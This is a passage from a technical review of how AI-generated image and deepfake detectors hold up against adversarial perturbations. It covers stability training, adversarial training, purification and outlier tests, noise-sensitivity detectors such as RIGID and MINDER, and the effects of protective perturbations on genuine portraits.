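Training for stability can work against detection when the only evidence of forgery is a faint trace u within the budget ε. Let x be the picture without the trace and x + u the forged one. The FARE loss is zero at x only if the new encoder satisfies φ(x + u) = φ₀(x), and zero at x + u only if φ(x + u) = φ₀(x + u). Both can hold only if the original encoder already gave the two pictures the same features, so no head on that encoder could have detected the trace.

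Training therefore requires a compromise, which limits how much a faint trace can affect the score. If the loss at x is at most κ², then φ(x) and φ(x + u) both lie within κ of φ₀(x), so they are at most 2κ apart. A linear head with weights w can separate their scores by at most 2κ‖w‖. Larger weights would increase the trace's effect on the score, but they would increase the effect of an attacker's feature shift by the same factor.

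The argument applies only to traces that fit within the perturbation budget. If a face swap leaves a seam that changes some pixels by 20 gray levels, training with perturbations of up to 4 gray levels doesn't have to make the features insensitive to it. A detector can also rely on broad cues such as composition and lighting, which seem to be important for CLIP-based detectors of wholly synthetic images.

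The results for UnivFD are consistent with a mild conflict between stability and accuracy. Its clean AUC fell by 0.031 with FARE-2 and by 0.070 with the more stable FARE-4. UnivFD-R2's clean accuracy at the fixed threshold rose, but this can happen if the new head's scores fit the threshold better, so AUC is the fairer comparison.

It isn't clear, though, that the lost evidence was faint. FARE-4 also lowered LLaVA's caption score by 11%, and captions describe things that anyone can see. UnivFD-R4's AUC margin above chance (0.5) fell by 17%. The two scales aren't really comparable, but these results don't suggest that the features lost far more forgery evidence than ordinary content. The experiment also used general images and wholly synthetic fakes, so it can't show what would happen with face swaps.

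One way to avoid the conflict is to use the stable features for a different task. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained DINOv2 to produce a 96-bit fingerprint, which their system compares with a registry of known AI-generated images. This task requires stability because an altered copy should have nearly the same fingerprint as the original. For images that aren't in the registry, the system relies on a separate detector, which the stable fingerprint doesn't protect.

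### Adversarial training on faces

The conflict looks more serious when the detector itself undergoes adversarial training. In *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on photographs from the CelebA, LFW and Selfie collections and synthetic faces from SFHQ and SDFace. Adversarial training gave equal weight to errors on clean and perturbed pictures, and increased ResNet-50's training time from 3.3 hours to 15.

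After ordinary training, the two networks classified over 99.8% of clean pictures from every collection correctly, but 0% of pictures perturbed by white-box PGD. After adversarial training, they classified between 71% and nearly 100% of the perturbed pictures correctly, depending on the collection. Clean accuracy barely changed on four of the five collections. On SDFace, whose faces come from Stable Diffusion, it fell from almost 100% to 83% for ResNet-50 and 85% for the transformer, perhaps because these fakes had fainter traces of forgery.

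Sun and colleagues then trained on only one collection of photographs and one of fakes, and tested on the others. The table shows accuracy on *clean* pictures from two unseen collections, before and after adversarial training:

| Network | Training data | Unseen photographs | Unseen fakes | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LFW, SFHQ | 94% → 2% | 87% → 99% | 91% → 50% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA, SDFace | 100% → 96% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 49% |
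| Transformer | LFW, SFHQ | 80% → 24% | 98% → 54% | 89% → 39% |
| Transformer | CelebA, SDFace | 100% → 92% | 98% → 28% | 99% → 60% |

The first ResNet-50 classified nearly every unseen face as fake, and the second classified nearly every one as real. On average, both did no better than guessing. The table leaves out the Selfie photographs, of which only 10% to 41% were classified correctly even before adversarial training.

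Sun and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness on unfamiliar data, citing the first ResNet-50, whose accuracy under attack on SDFace rose from 0% to 64.5%. But that network also labelled 98% of the clean CelebA photographs as fake. A detector so biased towards "fake" gets many perturbed fakes right without being able to tell them from real photographs.

These results fit the idea that adversarial training removed faint cues that worked across datasets and left coarser ones specific to the training pictures. Another possible explanation is that the scores shifted past the fixed threshold while still ranking fakes above photographs. AUCs would distinguish the two explanations, but Sun and colleagues report only accuracy.

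Sun and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained on general images. On one dataset, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.28% to 67.62% after adversarial training, and it stayed at 67.62% under attack. They found that the network had started to give fixed answers, which made it perfectly stable but useless as a detector.

A detector that classifies a reconstruction error instead of the picture itself was more successful. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, converts the picture into noise and then rebuilds it. The classifier receives the absolute difference between the picture and its reconstruction. With adversarial training, this detector was at least 99.89% accurate under attack on all five familiar collections.

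However, the attack doesn't seem to have used full knowledge of the detector. In the published training procedure, the search uses the classifier's gradient with respect to the picture and leaves out the reconstruction. One version's accuracy on unseen Selfie photographs also rose from 25.60% on clean pictures to 40.47% under attack. An attack on the complete detector should never raise its accuracy, because a competent attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

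### Whether the protection survives a change of data

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* tests a simpler form of adversarial training on five face-forgery detectors, including Xception. The researchers built training sets from 80% clean pictures and 20% pictures perturbed by up to 9 gray levels. They used three attacks: PGD, a one-step method called FGSM, and FPBA, which also alters the picture's frequencies. They trained all the detectors on FaceForensics++.

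The table gives the share of perturbed pictures that the detectors misclassified, averaged over detectors and attacks. This share includes pictures they would have misclassified without the perturbation. "Same design" means the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

| Perturbed pictures used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF-v2, same design | Celeb-DF-v2, other design |
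|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, computed on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar data, adversarial training worked very well, especially with several attacks and surrogates. On Celeb-DF-v2, a face-swap dataset absent from training, most of the benefit disappeared. When the surrogate had the same design, only the two training sets that used FPBA alone reduced errors in the paper's main comparison. Training on FGSM raised the average error rate from 53.0% to 66.1%. Mamede and colleagues call the benefits "less reliable" across datasets, which understates how poor these results are.

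Performance on clean images didn't drop substantially. The average AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 before adversarial training and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterwards. On Celeb-DF-v2, the average AUC rose slightly, from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. This seems to contradict the idea that making features more stable removes evidence of forgery.

The difference is probably due to the training method. FARE repeats its search as the encoder changes, so the encoder has to become less sensitive in general. Here, the training sets contained ready-made perturbations, and a detector could learn to recognise those patterns while remaining sensitive to others. The results for individual attacks support this. After training on PGD, the five detectors misclassified at most 0.3% of pictures perturbed with PGD, but 7% to 43% of those perturbed with FGSM and 11% to 38% with FPBA. The researchers suspect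 that the detectors overfitted to the perturbations in their training data. If so, the detectors kept the evidence of forgery because they never became much less sensitive to perturbations in general.

The researchers also computed all the test perturbations on the five original detectors, not on the retrained ones, so the 1.1% in the table measures how well a detector handles the kinds of perturbation it trained on. An attacker who searched for new perturbations on the retrained detector could do much better.

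### Adding statistics that attacks tend to ignore

Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, don't use adversarial training. They argue that current attacks mainly change a picture's content and its simpler statistics, such as averages and variances, and leave other traces of the generator in place. They therefore give detectors two kinds of extra information.

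The first is a noise residual, an estimate of the noise in a picture with most of its visible content removed. The second consists of the mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis of the frequency components. For values X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, kurtosis is the average of (X − μ)⁴ divided by σ⁴. It is very sensitive to a few extreme values. For example, 200 components, half with a strength of +1 and half with −1, have a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 1. If one changes to +10 and another to −10, the variance only doubles, but the kurtosis rises to about 25. Many generators enlarge images in a way that leaves regular pixel patterns, which appear as a few unusually strong frequencies.

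Shahjahan and colleagues added these features, along with shuffled and rotated image patches, to D³, a detector built on a frozen CLIP. The detector's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 97.15% on one set of attacked images, and from 75–86% to 91–95% on six others.

These attacks, however, changed the image generator itself so that its faces would fool surrogate classifiers, rather than adding small perturbations to finished pictures. The resulting pictures could differ visibly, for example by having a smile. RAID does use pixel perturbations, and on it the improved detector's average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real pictures) rose only from 0.857 to 0.8725. Shahjahan and colleagues consider such perturbations a lesser threat because they reduce image quality. That is a reasonable criticism of RAID's images, but it doesn't apply to changes of one gray level.

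The comparison also favours the new detector because its training data included ordinary faces from the same source as the attacked ones, while the original D³ used its published parameters. A retrained version with only first-order statistics scored 85.3%, which suggests that the new data and other changes explain only a small part of the gain.

The apparent role of kurtosis is harder to explain. Versions with statistics up to the second and third order scored 79.0% and 79.6%, below the first-order version, but adding kurtosis raised the score to 97.15%. According to the published formulas, the D³ version computes its statistics from CLIP features of three views of a picture, apparently using three values at a time. Any three numbers that aren't all equal have a kurtosis of exactly 1.5, so kurtosis couldn't provide useful information there. Unless the code differs from the formulas, something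 else must have caused the jump.

The explanation is more plausible for the five older detectors that Shahjahan and colleagues also modified, where the statistics describe the frequencies of the picture itself. One of these, DCT, originally lost 53% to 88% of its recall (the share of fakes it catches) under attacks guided by three different surrogates. With the new statistics, it lost 10% to 28%.

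Shahjahan and colleagues also ran a preliminary informed attack on the improved DCT detector, using fakes optimised to match the kurtosis of real photographs. Recall fell by about 30%, slightly more than under the worst uninformed attack. They say this result needs further experiments, and they didn't report a similar attack on the improved D³.

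## Spotting perturbed images and using sensitivity to find forgeries

Retraining an encoder to resist perturbations can reduce its accuracy, and the protection often fails on unfamiliar data. Some researchers therefore leave the detector unchanged and either filter the picture first or check it for signs of perturbation. Others use sensitivity to find forgeries by adding noise to a picture and treating an unusually large feature shift as a sign that the picture came from a generator.

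### Cleaning a picture and comparing the verdicts

Input cleaning, or purification, applies a mild filter that should disrupt a perturbation but leave the face intact. The filter may blur the image slightly, round each pixel value to one of 16 levels, or replace each value with the median of the 3 × 3 square around it.

A median filter can disrupt a perturbation without making it smaller. Suppose a patch of skin has a uniform value of 100, and a perturbation changes each value to 98 or 102 in a pattern that looks random. A 3×3 median filter gives each pixel the majority value in its square, which is still 98 or 102, but this reverses the sign of the change at about 36% of pixels. If the original signs all matched the gradient, 64% of pixels now help the attacker and 36% work against them, so only about 27% of the first-order effect on the score remains. Broad patterns survive better because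 the changes to neighbouring pixels already have the same sign.

Cleaning can also remove faint traces of forgery, much as compression does. A more cautious approach is to score the picture x before and after cleaning and measure the difference, |f(T(x)) − f(x)|, where f is the detector's score before conversion to a probability and T is the cleaning filter. A large change suggests a perturbation, though it doesn't show whether the picture is real or fake.

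Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, tested this on six detectors that share a CLIP encoder but tune it differently. They used a 3 × 3 median filter. Their perturbed pictures included 1,002 synthetic portraits they had entered in a deepfake competition, with changes of at most 2 gray levels, and three other sets with changes of up to 8. The table gives the AUC for telling perturbed pictures from unperturbed ones:

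| Detector | Competition portraits | Other generated images | Face swaps | Re-enactments | Face swaps after JPEG (quality 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Frozen CLIP, linear head | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| CLIP, all parameters tuned | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| GenD | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CLIP with LoRA | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
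| ForAda (CLIP with added modules) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

If we assume that the scores of perturbed and unperturbed pictures follow normal distributions of equal width, we can roughly convert these AUCs into detection rates. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to catching about 90% of perturbed pictures, 0.89 to about 54%, and 0.68 to about 16%.

The 0.98 probably overstates how well Effort spots perturbed images, because Effort was one of the twelve detectors used to compute the perturbations. Disrupting a perturbation with a filter has the largest effect on the detector it was tuned to. In a smaller test, a detector combining two encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, separated images with perturbations computed on that same detector from clean fakes with an AUC of 0.997. On the same images, the DINOv3 version of GenD had an AUC of 0.384, worse than guessing.

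Effort also did best on the other three sets, where the perturbations targeted ForAda, the SigLIP and DINOv2 detector, or several detectors jointly. LoRA, which updated about 1% of the parameters, did worse than full tuning, although Kim and colleagues had expected the signal to be strongest in detectors that changed CLIP least. They do not explain Effort's advantage. They also note that an attacker who knew about the test could try to evade Effort and the comparison together.

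Compression is a more immediate problem. Effort's AUC on face swaps fell from 0.85 at JPEG quality 95 to 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47 at quality 70. Dell'Anna and colleagues measured that Facebook saves pictures at qualities between 61 and 92, so this signal would be weak or absent in many of them. Combining four filters raised the AUC at quality 80 only from 0.68 to 0.74.

Compression can also cause false alarms. In an earlier experiment, Kim and colleagues cropped each picture in three ways and recorded how the scores of eight detectors changed. A classifier trained on these 24 changes had an AUC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of clean fakes. But on the competition's test images, its false-alarm rate rose from 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more to 87.2% for those below 50. Some of these may not have been false alarms, since other entrants could also have perturbed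 their pictures. Still, in a controlled test, compressing real photographs changed the detectors' scores in almost the same way as a perturbation did.

In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) optimised pictures to match chosen captions according to CLIP, and found that converting the pictures to greyscale sharply reduced the match. A rule based on this drop classified pictures as altered or unaltered with 91% accuracy on ImageNet. The rule relies on the alteration using colour, which other perturbations may not do.

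### Looking for outliers among the features

Another approach is to check whether a picture's features are unusual. Euclidean distance from the average isn't a good measure of this, because some features vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the differences:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here μ is the average feature vector of a reference collection, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a shift of 5 from the average gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. Forgery detectors need separate reference collections of real and fake pictures, and a picture is suspicious if it lies far from both.

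This test failed when Kim and colleagues applied it to one layer in each of two detectors. Its AUCs for separating perturbed pictures from all the others were only 0.515 and 0.427. Against compressed real photographs, the AUCs fell to between 0.010 and 0.182, so compression usually pushed features farther out than the perturbations did.

Combining distances from five layers of DINOv2 separated perturbed images from real photographs, clean fakes and compressed photographs with an AUC of 1.000 in a test with 100 pictures per category. But after the team recalculated the averages and covariances on a much larger collection, the same decision rule caught 0% of their 1,002 perturbed portraits. None of the five repairs they tried caught more than 4.4%.

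The small size of the pilot is a more likely cause of the 6.75-fold increase in average distance than the broader spread of features in the larger collection, which Kim and colleagues blame. A broader spread on its own makes Mahalanobis distances smaller. A few hundred pictures can't reliably determine the covariance of about 1,000 features, so almost any picture left out of the calculation can look like an outlier.

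If a perturbation gives a picture exactly the same features as an ordinary photograph, no test on those features can separate the two, even with more data. Sabour and colleagues came close to such a match on general photographs.

### Do perturbed pictures gather in one region?

Krakover and colleagues take a more optimistic view. They argue that perturbed pictures concentrate in a particular region of CLIP's feature space, which text can describe. Their method needs neither the attacked classifier nor any knowledge of the attack:

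1. CLIP compares a picture with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and gives ten cosine similarities.
2. The method rescales each similarity using its average and standard deviation over 200 clean pictures.
3. It combines the ten numbers into a weighted sum. The weights come from the direction in which the similarities of the clean pictures vary most.

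The tests used general pictures perturbed against four classifiers. The AUC ranged from 0.83 to 0.998 for the five attacks with a budget of 8 gray levels. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which search for small perturbations instead of using up a fixed budget.

If all perturbed pictures gathered in one region, the type of attack should matter less. Krakover and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to the shape of the perturbations, because DeepFool's and Carlini-Wagner's follow the edges in a picture more closely, while the others look more like random noise. But the size of the perturbations is an equally plausible cause, since CLIP's features shift farther as the budget grows and the experiment didn't vary size and shape separately.

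The region may therefore represent visible or nearly visible noise rather than a deliberate attack. Testing the method on clean photographs with ordinary noise or compression added would help settle this, but the main experiments compare perturbed pictures only with clean ones. They also don't include perturbations computed on CLIP itself, which could move the features elsewhere.

The method also depends partly on attack data, because Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by their performance on validation images. The choice matters a lot. "An image with noise" was useful, but "A noisy image" barely separated clean pictures from perturbed ones.

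### Adding noise to find generated images

RIGID, a detector by He, Chen and Ho (2024), in *RIGID*, makes use of an encoder's sensitivity. It requires no training and no generated images:

1. DINOv2 computes the features of the picture.
2. RIGID adds slight random noise to the picture, and DINOv2 computes the features again.
3. If the cosine similarity between the two feature vectors falls below a threshold, RIGID labels the picture as generated. The threshold is usually set so that about 95% of real pictures pass.

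The Jacobian shows what the score measures when the noise is very weak. If the noise has standard deviation λ and the features have length 1, the expected drop in similarity is about

(λ²/2)(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the Jacobian. A picture with a larger total sensitivity should therefore have a lower score. In practice, the noise is usually too strong for this linear prediction to hold, so RIGID really measures how the encoder responds over a wider range.

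He and colleagues report that RIGID averaged an AUC of 0.867 on images from nine generators trained on ImageNet and 0.877 on bedroom images from seven generators. The ResNet-50 detector trained on ProGAN scored 0.676 and 0.858 on the same two sets. RIGID did worst on DiT, a diffusion transformer, with an AUC of 0.721. It also works much less well when CLIP or ResNet-50 is the encoder.

The reason generated images are more sensitive is not settled. In *Probing Perturbation Invariance in DINOv2*, Labaz and Rumezhak suggest that DINOv2's features are less stable for generated images because these differ from its training images. The average responses for real and generated images differed by at most 0.13 standard deviations under a mild blur used in DINOv2's training, but by up to 0.93 under noise that was not used in training.

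But not all generated images are more sensitive. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested their own version of RIGID on 800 photographs and 700 generated images. The results for two of the seven generators show how much the strength of the noise matters:

| Noise (gray levels) | Similarity, photographs | Similarity, BigGAN | Similarity, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUC, BigGAN | AUC, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
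|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.995 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.534 |
| 13 | 0.947 | 0.811 | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.405 |
| 77 | 0.389 | 0.418 | 0.650 | 0.446 | 0.149 |

At 13 gray levels, Stable Diffusion's images were less sensitive than photographs, so the detector ranked them as more likely to be real. This means unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation for sensitivity. Zhou and Wang suggest that these images are locally smooth, which may make their features more stable. He and colleagues had concluded that RIGID isn't sensitive to its settings, but this audit suggests that users have to check the noise level for each type of generator. Zhou and Wang used the base version of DINOv2, and a larger one might do better.

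### RIGID on faces

Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models*, tested RIGID on 16 sets of faces from DF40. Its AUC averaged 0.735 but ranged from 0.987 for StyleGAN3 to 0.287 for HeyGen, which makes talking avatars. Replacing RIGID's noise with a slight blur raised the average to 0.867. Comparing a blurred copy with a sharpened one raised it to 0.888.

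Part of this gain has little to do with the encoder. For one face generator, CollabDiff, adding up how much the blur changed the pixels gave an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.970 using DINOv2. CollabDiff's faces contain more fine detail than the real ones, so blurring changes them more. For StyleGAN2, the pixel measure was no better than guessing (0.477), while DINOv2 reached 0.933.

Blur performed poorly on general images, with an AUC of 0.539 compared with 0.812 for noise. Tsai and colleagues therefore built MINDER, which measures the feature shift under both noise and blur and uses the smaller one, so an image counts as generated only if it is sensitive to both. MINDER scored 0.853 on faces and 0.786 on general images.

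These methods don't help much with local forgeries. The average AUC was 0.529 for face swaps and 0.548 for re-enactments, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The feature shift is measured over the whole image, so the unaltered parts can mask changes to the face. RIGID and MINDER are better suited to synthetic portraits than to the forgeries that many face detectors target.

Resolution is another weakness of RIGID. When Zhou, Deng and Wang shrank genuine portraits from 1,024 × 1,024 to 256 × 256 pixels in *Rethinking Perturbation-Based Training-Free Method for Deepfake Face Detection*, RIGID classified only 14.4% of them as real. They explain that shrinking a picture makes neighboring pixels differ more, so noise moves its features farther. RIGID was also slow in their tests, taking about a quarter of a second per face on a high-end graphics processor and minutes for some very large pictures.

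To fix this, they enlarge small pictures, add the noise, and then shrink both copies to 224 × 224 before computing the features. On unprocessed faces, this raised the AUC from 0.625 to 0.798 and cut the time to 27 milliseconds. On the dataset's two hardest subsets, which contain more heavily altered fakes, the AUC stayed below 0.5.

Later methods mostly replace random noise with more specific changes. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) changes fine detail, measures the feature shift in separate patches of an enlarged picture and averages the results. *RA-Det* (2026) also relies on the features of generated images shifting more than those of natural ones under small, structured perturbations. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) perturbs selected frequencies, which takes a single Fourier transform per picture, and reports running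 10 to 100 times faster than most of the detectors it was compared with.

### What a computed perturbation would do to RIGID

No published work seems to test RIGID against computed perturbations, and Zhou and Wang explicitly exclude them from their audit. Their likely effect on RIGID depends on what they target.

A perturbation designed only to shift the features might make a forgery easier for RIGID to detect. Perturbations like those of Pulfer and colleagues move DINOv2's features far from the originals. If RIGID's noise disrupted such a perturbation, the noisy copy's features would move back towards those of the unperturbed forgery, and their similarity to the perturbed forgery's features could fall far below the threshold. If the perturbation survived the noise, RIGID might not flag the image. A perturbation computed on a different encoder might hardly affect the test.

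An attacker could also target RIGID's score, which is a differentiable function of the pixels. The random noise makes this harder, because the perturbation has to work for many noise patterns. But attacks that average over random changes exist, so the noise alone is unlikely to be a reliable defence.

Training-free detectors that measure how accurately an image generator's autoencoder reproduces a picture are also vulnerable. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* found that attacks still worked when the attacker and the defender used different autoencoders. The paper cautions that these perturbations may not fool trained classifiers. Using both kinds of detector together might therefore make evasion harder, but this is untested, and the paper leaves attacks on both to future work.

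### Genuine photographs with protective perturbations

People can also perturb their own photographs to protect them from face swapping. Face-swapping programs commonly use an encoder to turn a portrait into features that represent the person's identity, then generate a new face from those features. If someone publishes a portrait with a perturbation that shifts those features, a swapped face made from it should look less like them.

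The relighting method of Lyu and colleagues (2026) is one example. The perturbations of Xu and colleagues (2025) protect portraits against a different threat, image generators that learn a person's appearance from a few photographs.

A detector that looks for perturbations would probably flag portraits like these, even though they are genuine. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained small additions to CLIP on 1,999 clean face photographs and 8,000 perturbed ones, made with eight attacks. One attack, TIPIM, was designed to hide people's identities from face-recognition systems. The detector was 99.8% accurate at separating clean photographs from those perturbed with TIPIM. A version trained on only one of the other attacks, FGSM, was still 94.5% accurate.

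All the perturbed pictures in that experiment were made from photographs of real people, so none of the pictures correctly flagged as perturbed were forgeries. The experiment didn't test a forgery detector on them, and there seems to be no published test of how face-forgery detectors classify protected portraits, so the practical consequences below are inferences.

Suppose a website receives 10,000 portraits, of which 500 are genuine portraits perturbed for protection and 20 are perturbed forgeries. A test that catches 90% of perturbations and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 450 protected portraits, 18 forgeries and 474 unperturbed pictures. About 2% of the flagged pictures would be perturbed forgeries. Even a perfect test would flag 25 protected portraits for every perturbed forgery, because it detects perturbations but not the reasons for them.

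RIGID could make a more serious mistake and call a genuine portrait synthetic. It labels a picture as generated when added noise moves its features too far, which might happen if the noise disrupted a protective perturbation. An ordinary detector such as GenD may be less affected, because a perturbation aimed at an identity encoder doesn't necessarily shift features along the direction GenD's head uses.

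An input-cleaning filter that disrupts a forger's perturbation can also disrupt one added to protect a photograph. Someone who wants to swap the face could therefore clean the photograph first.
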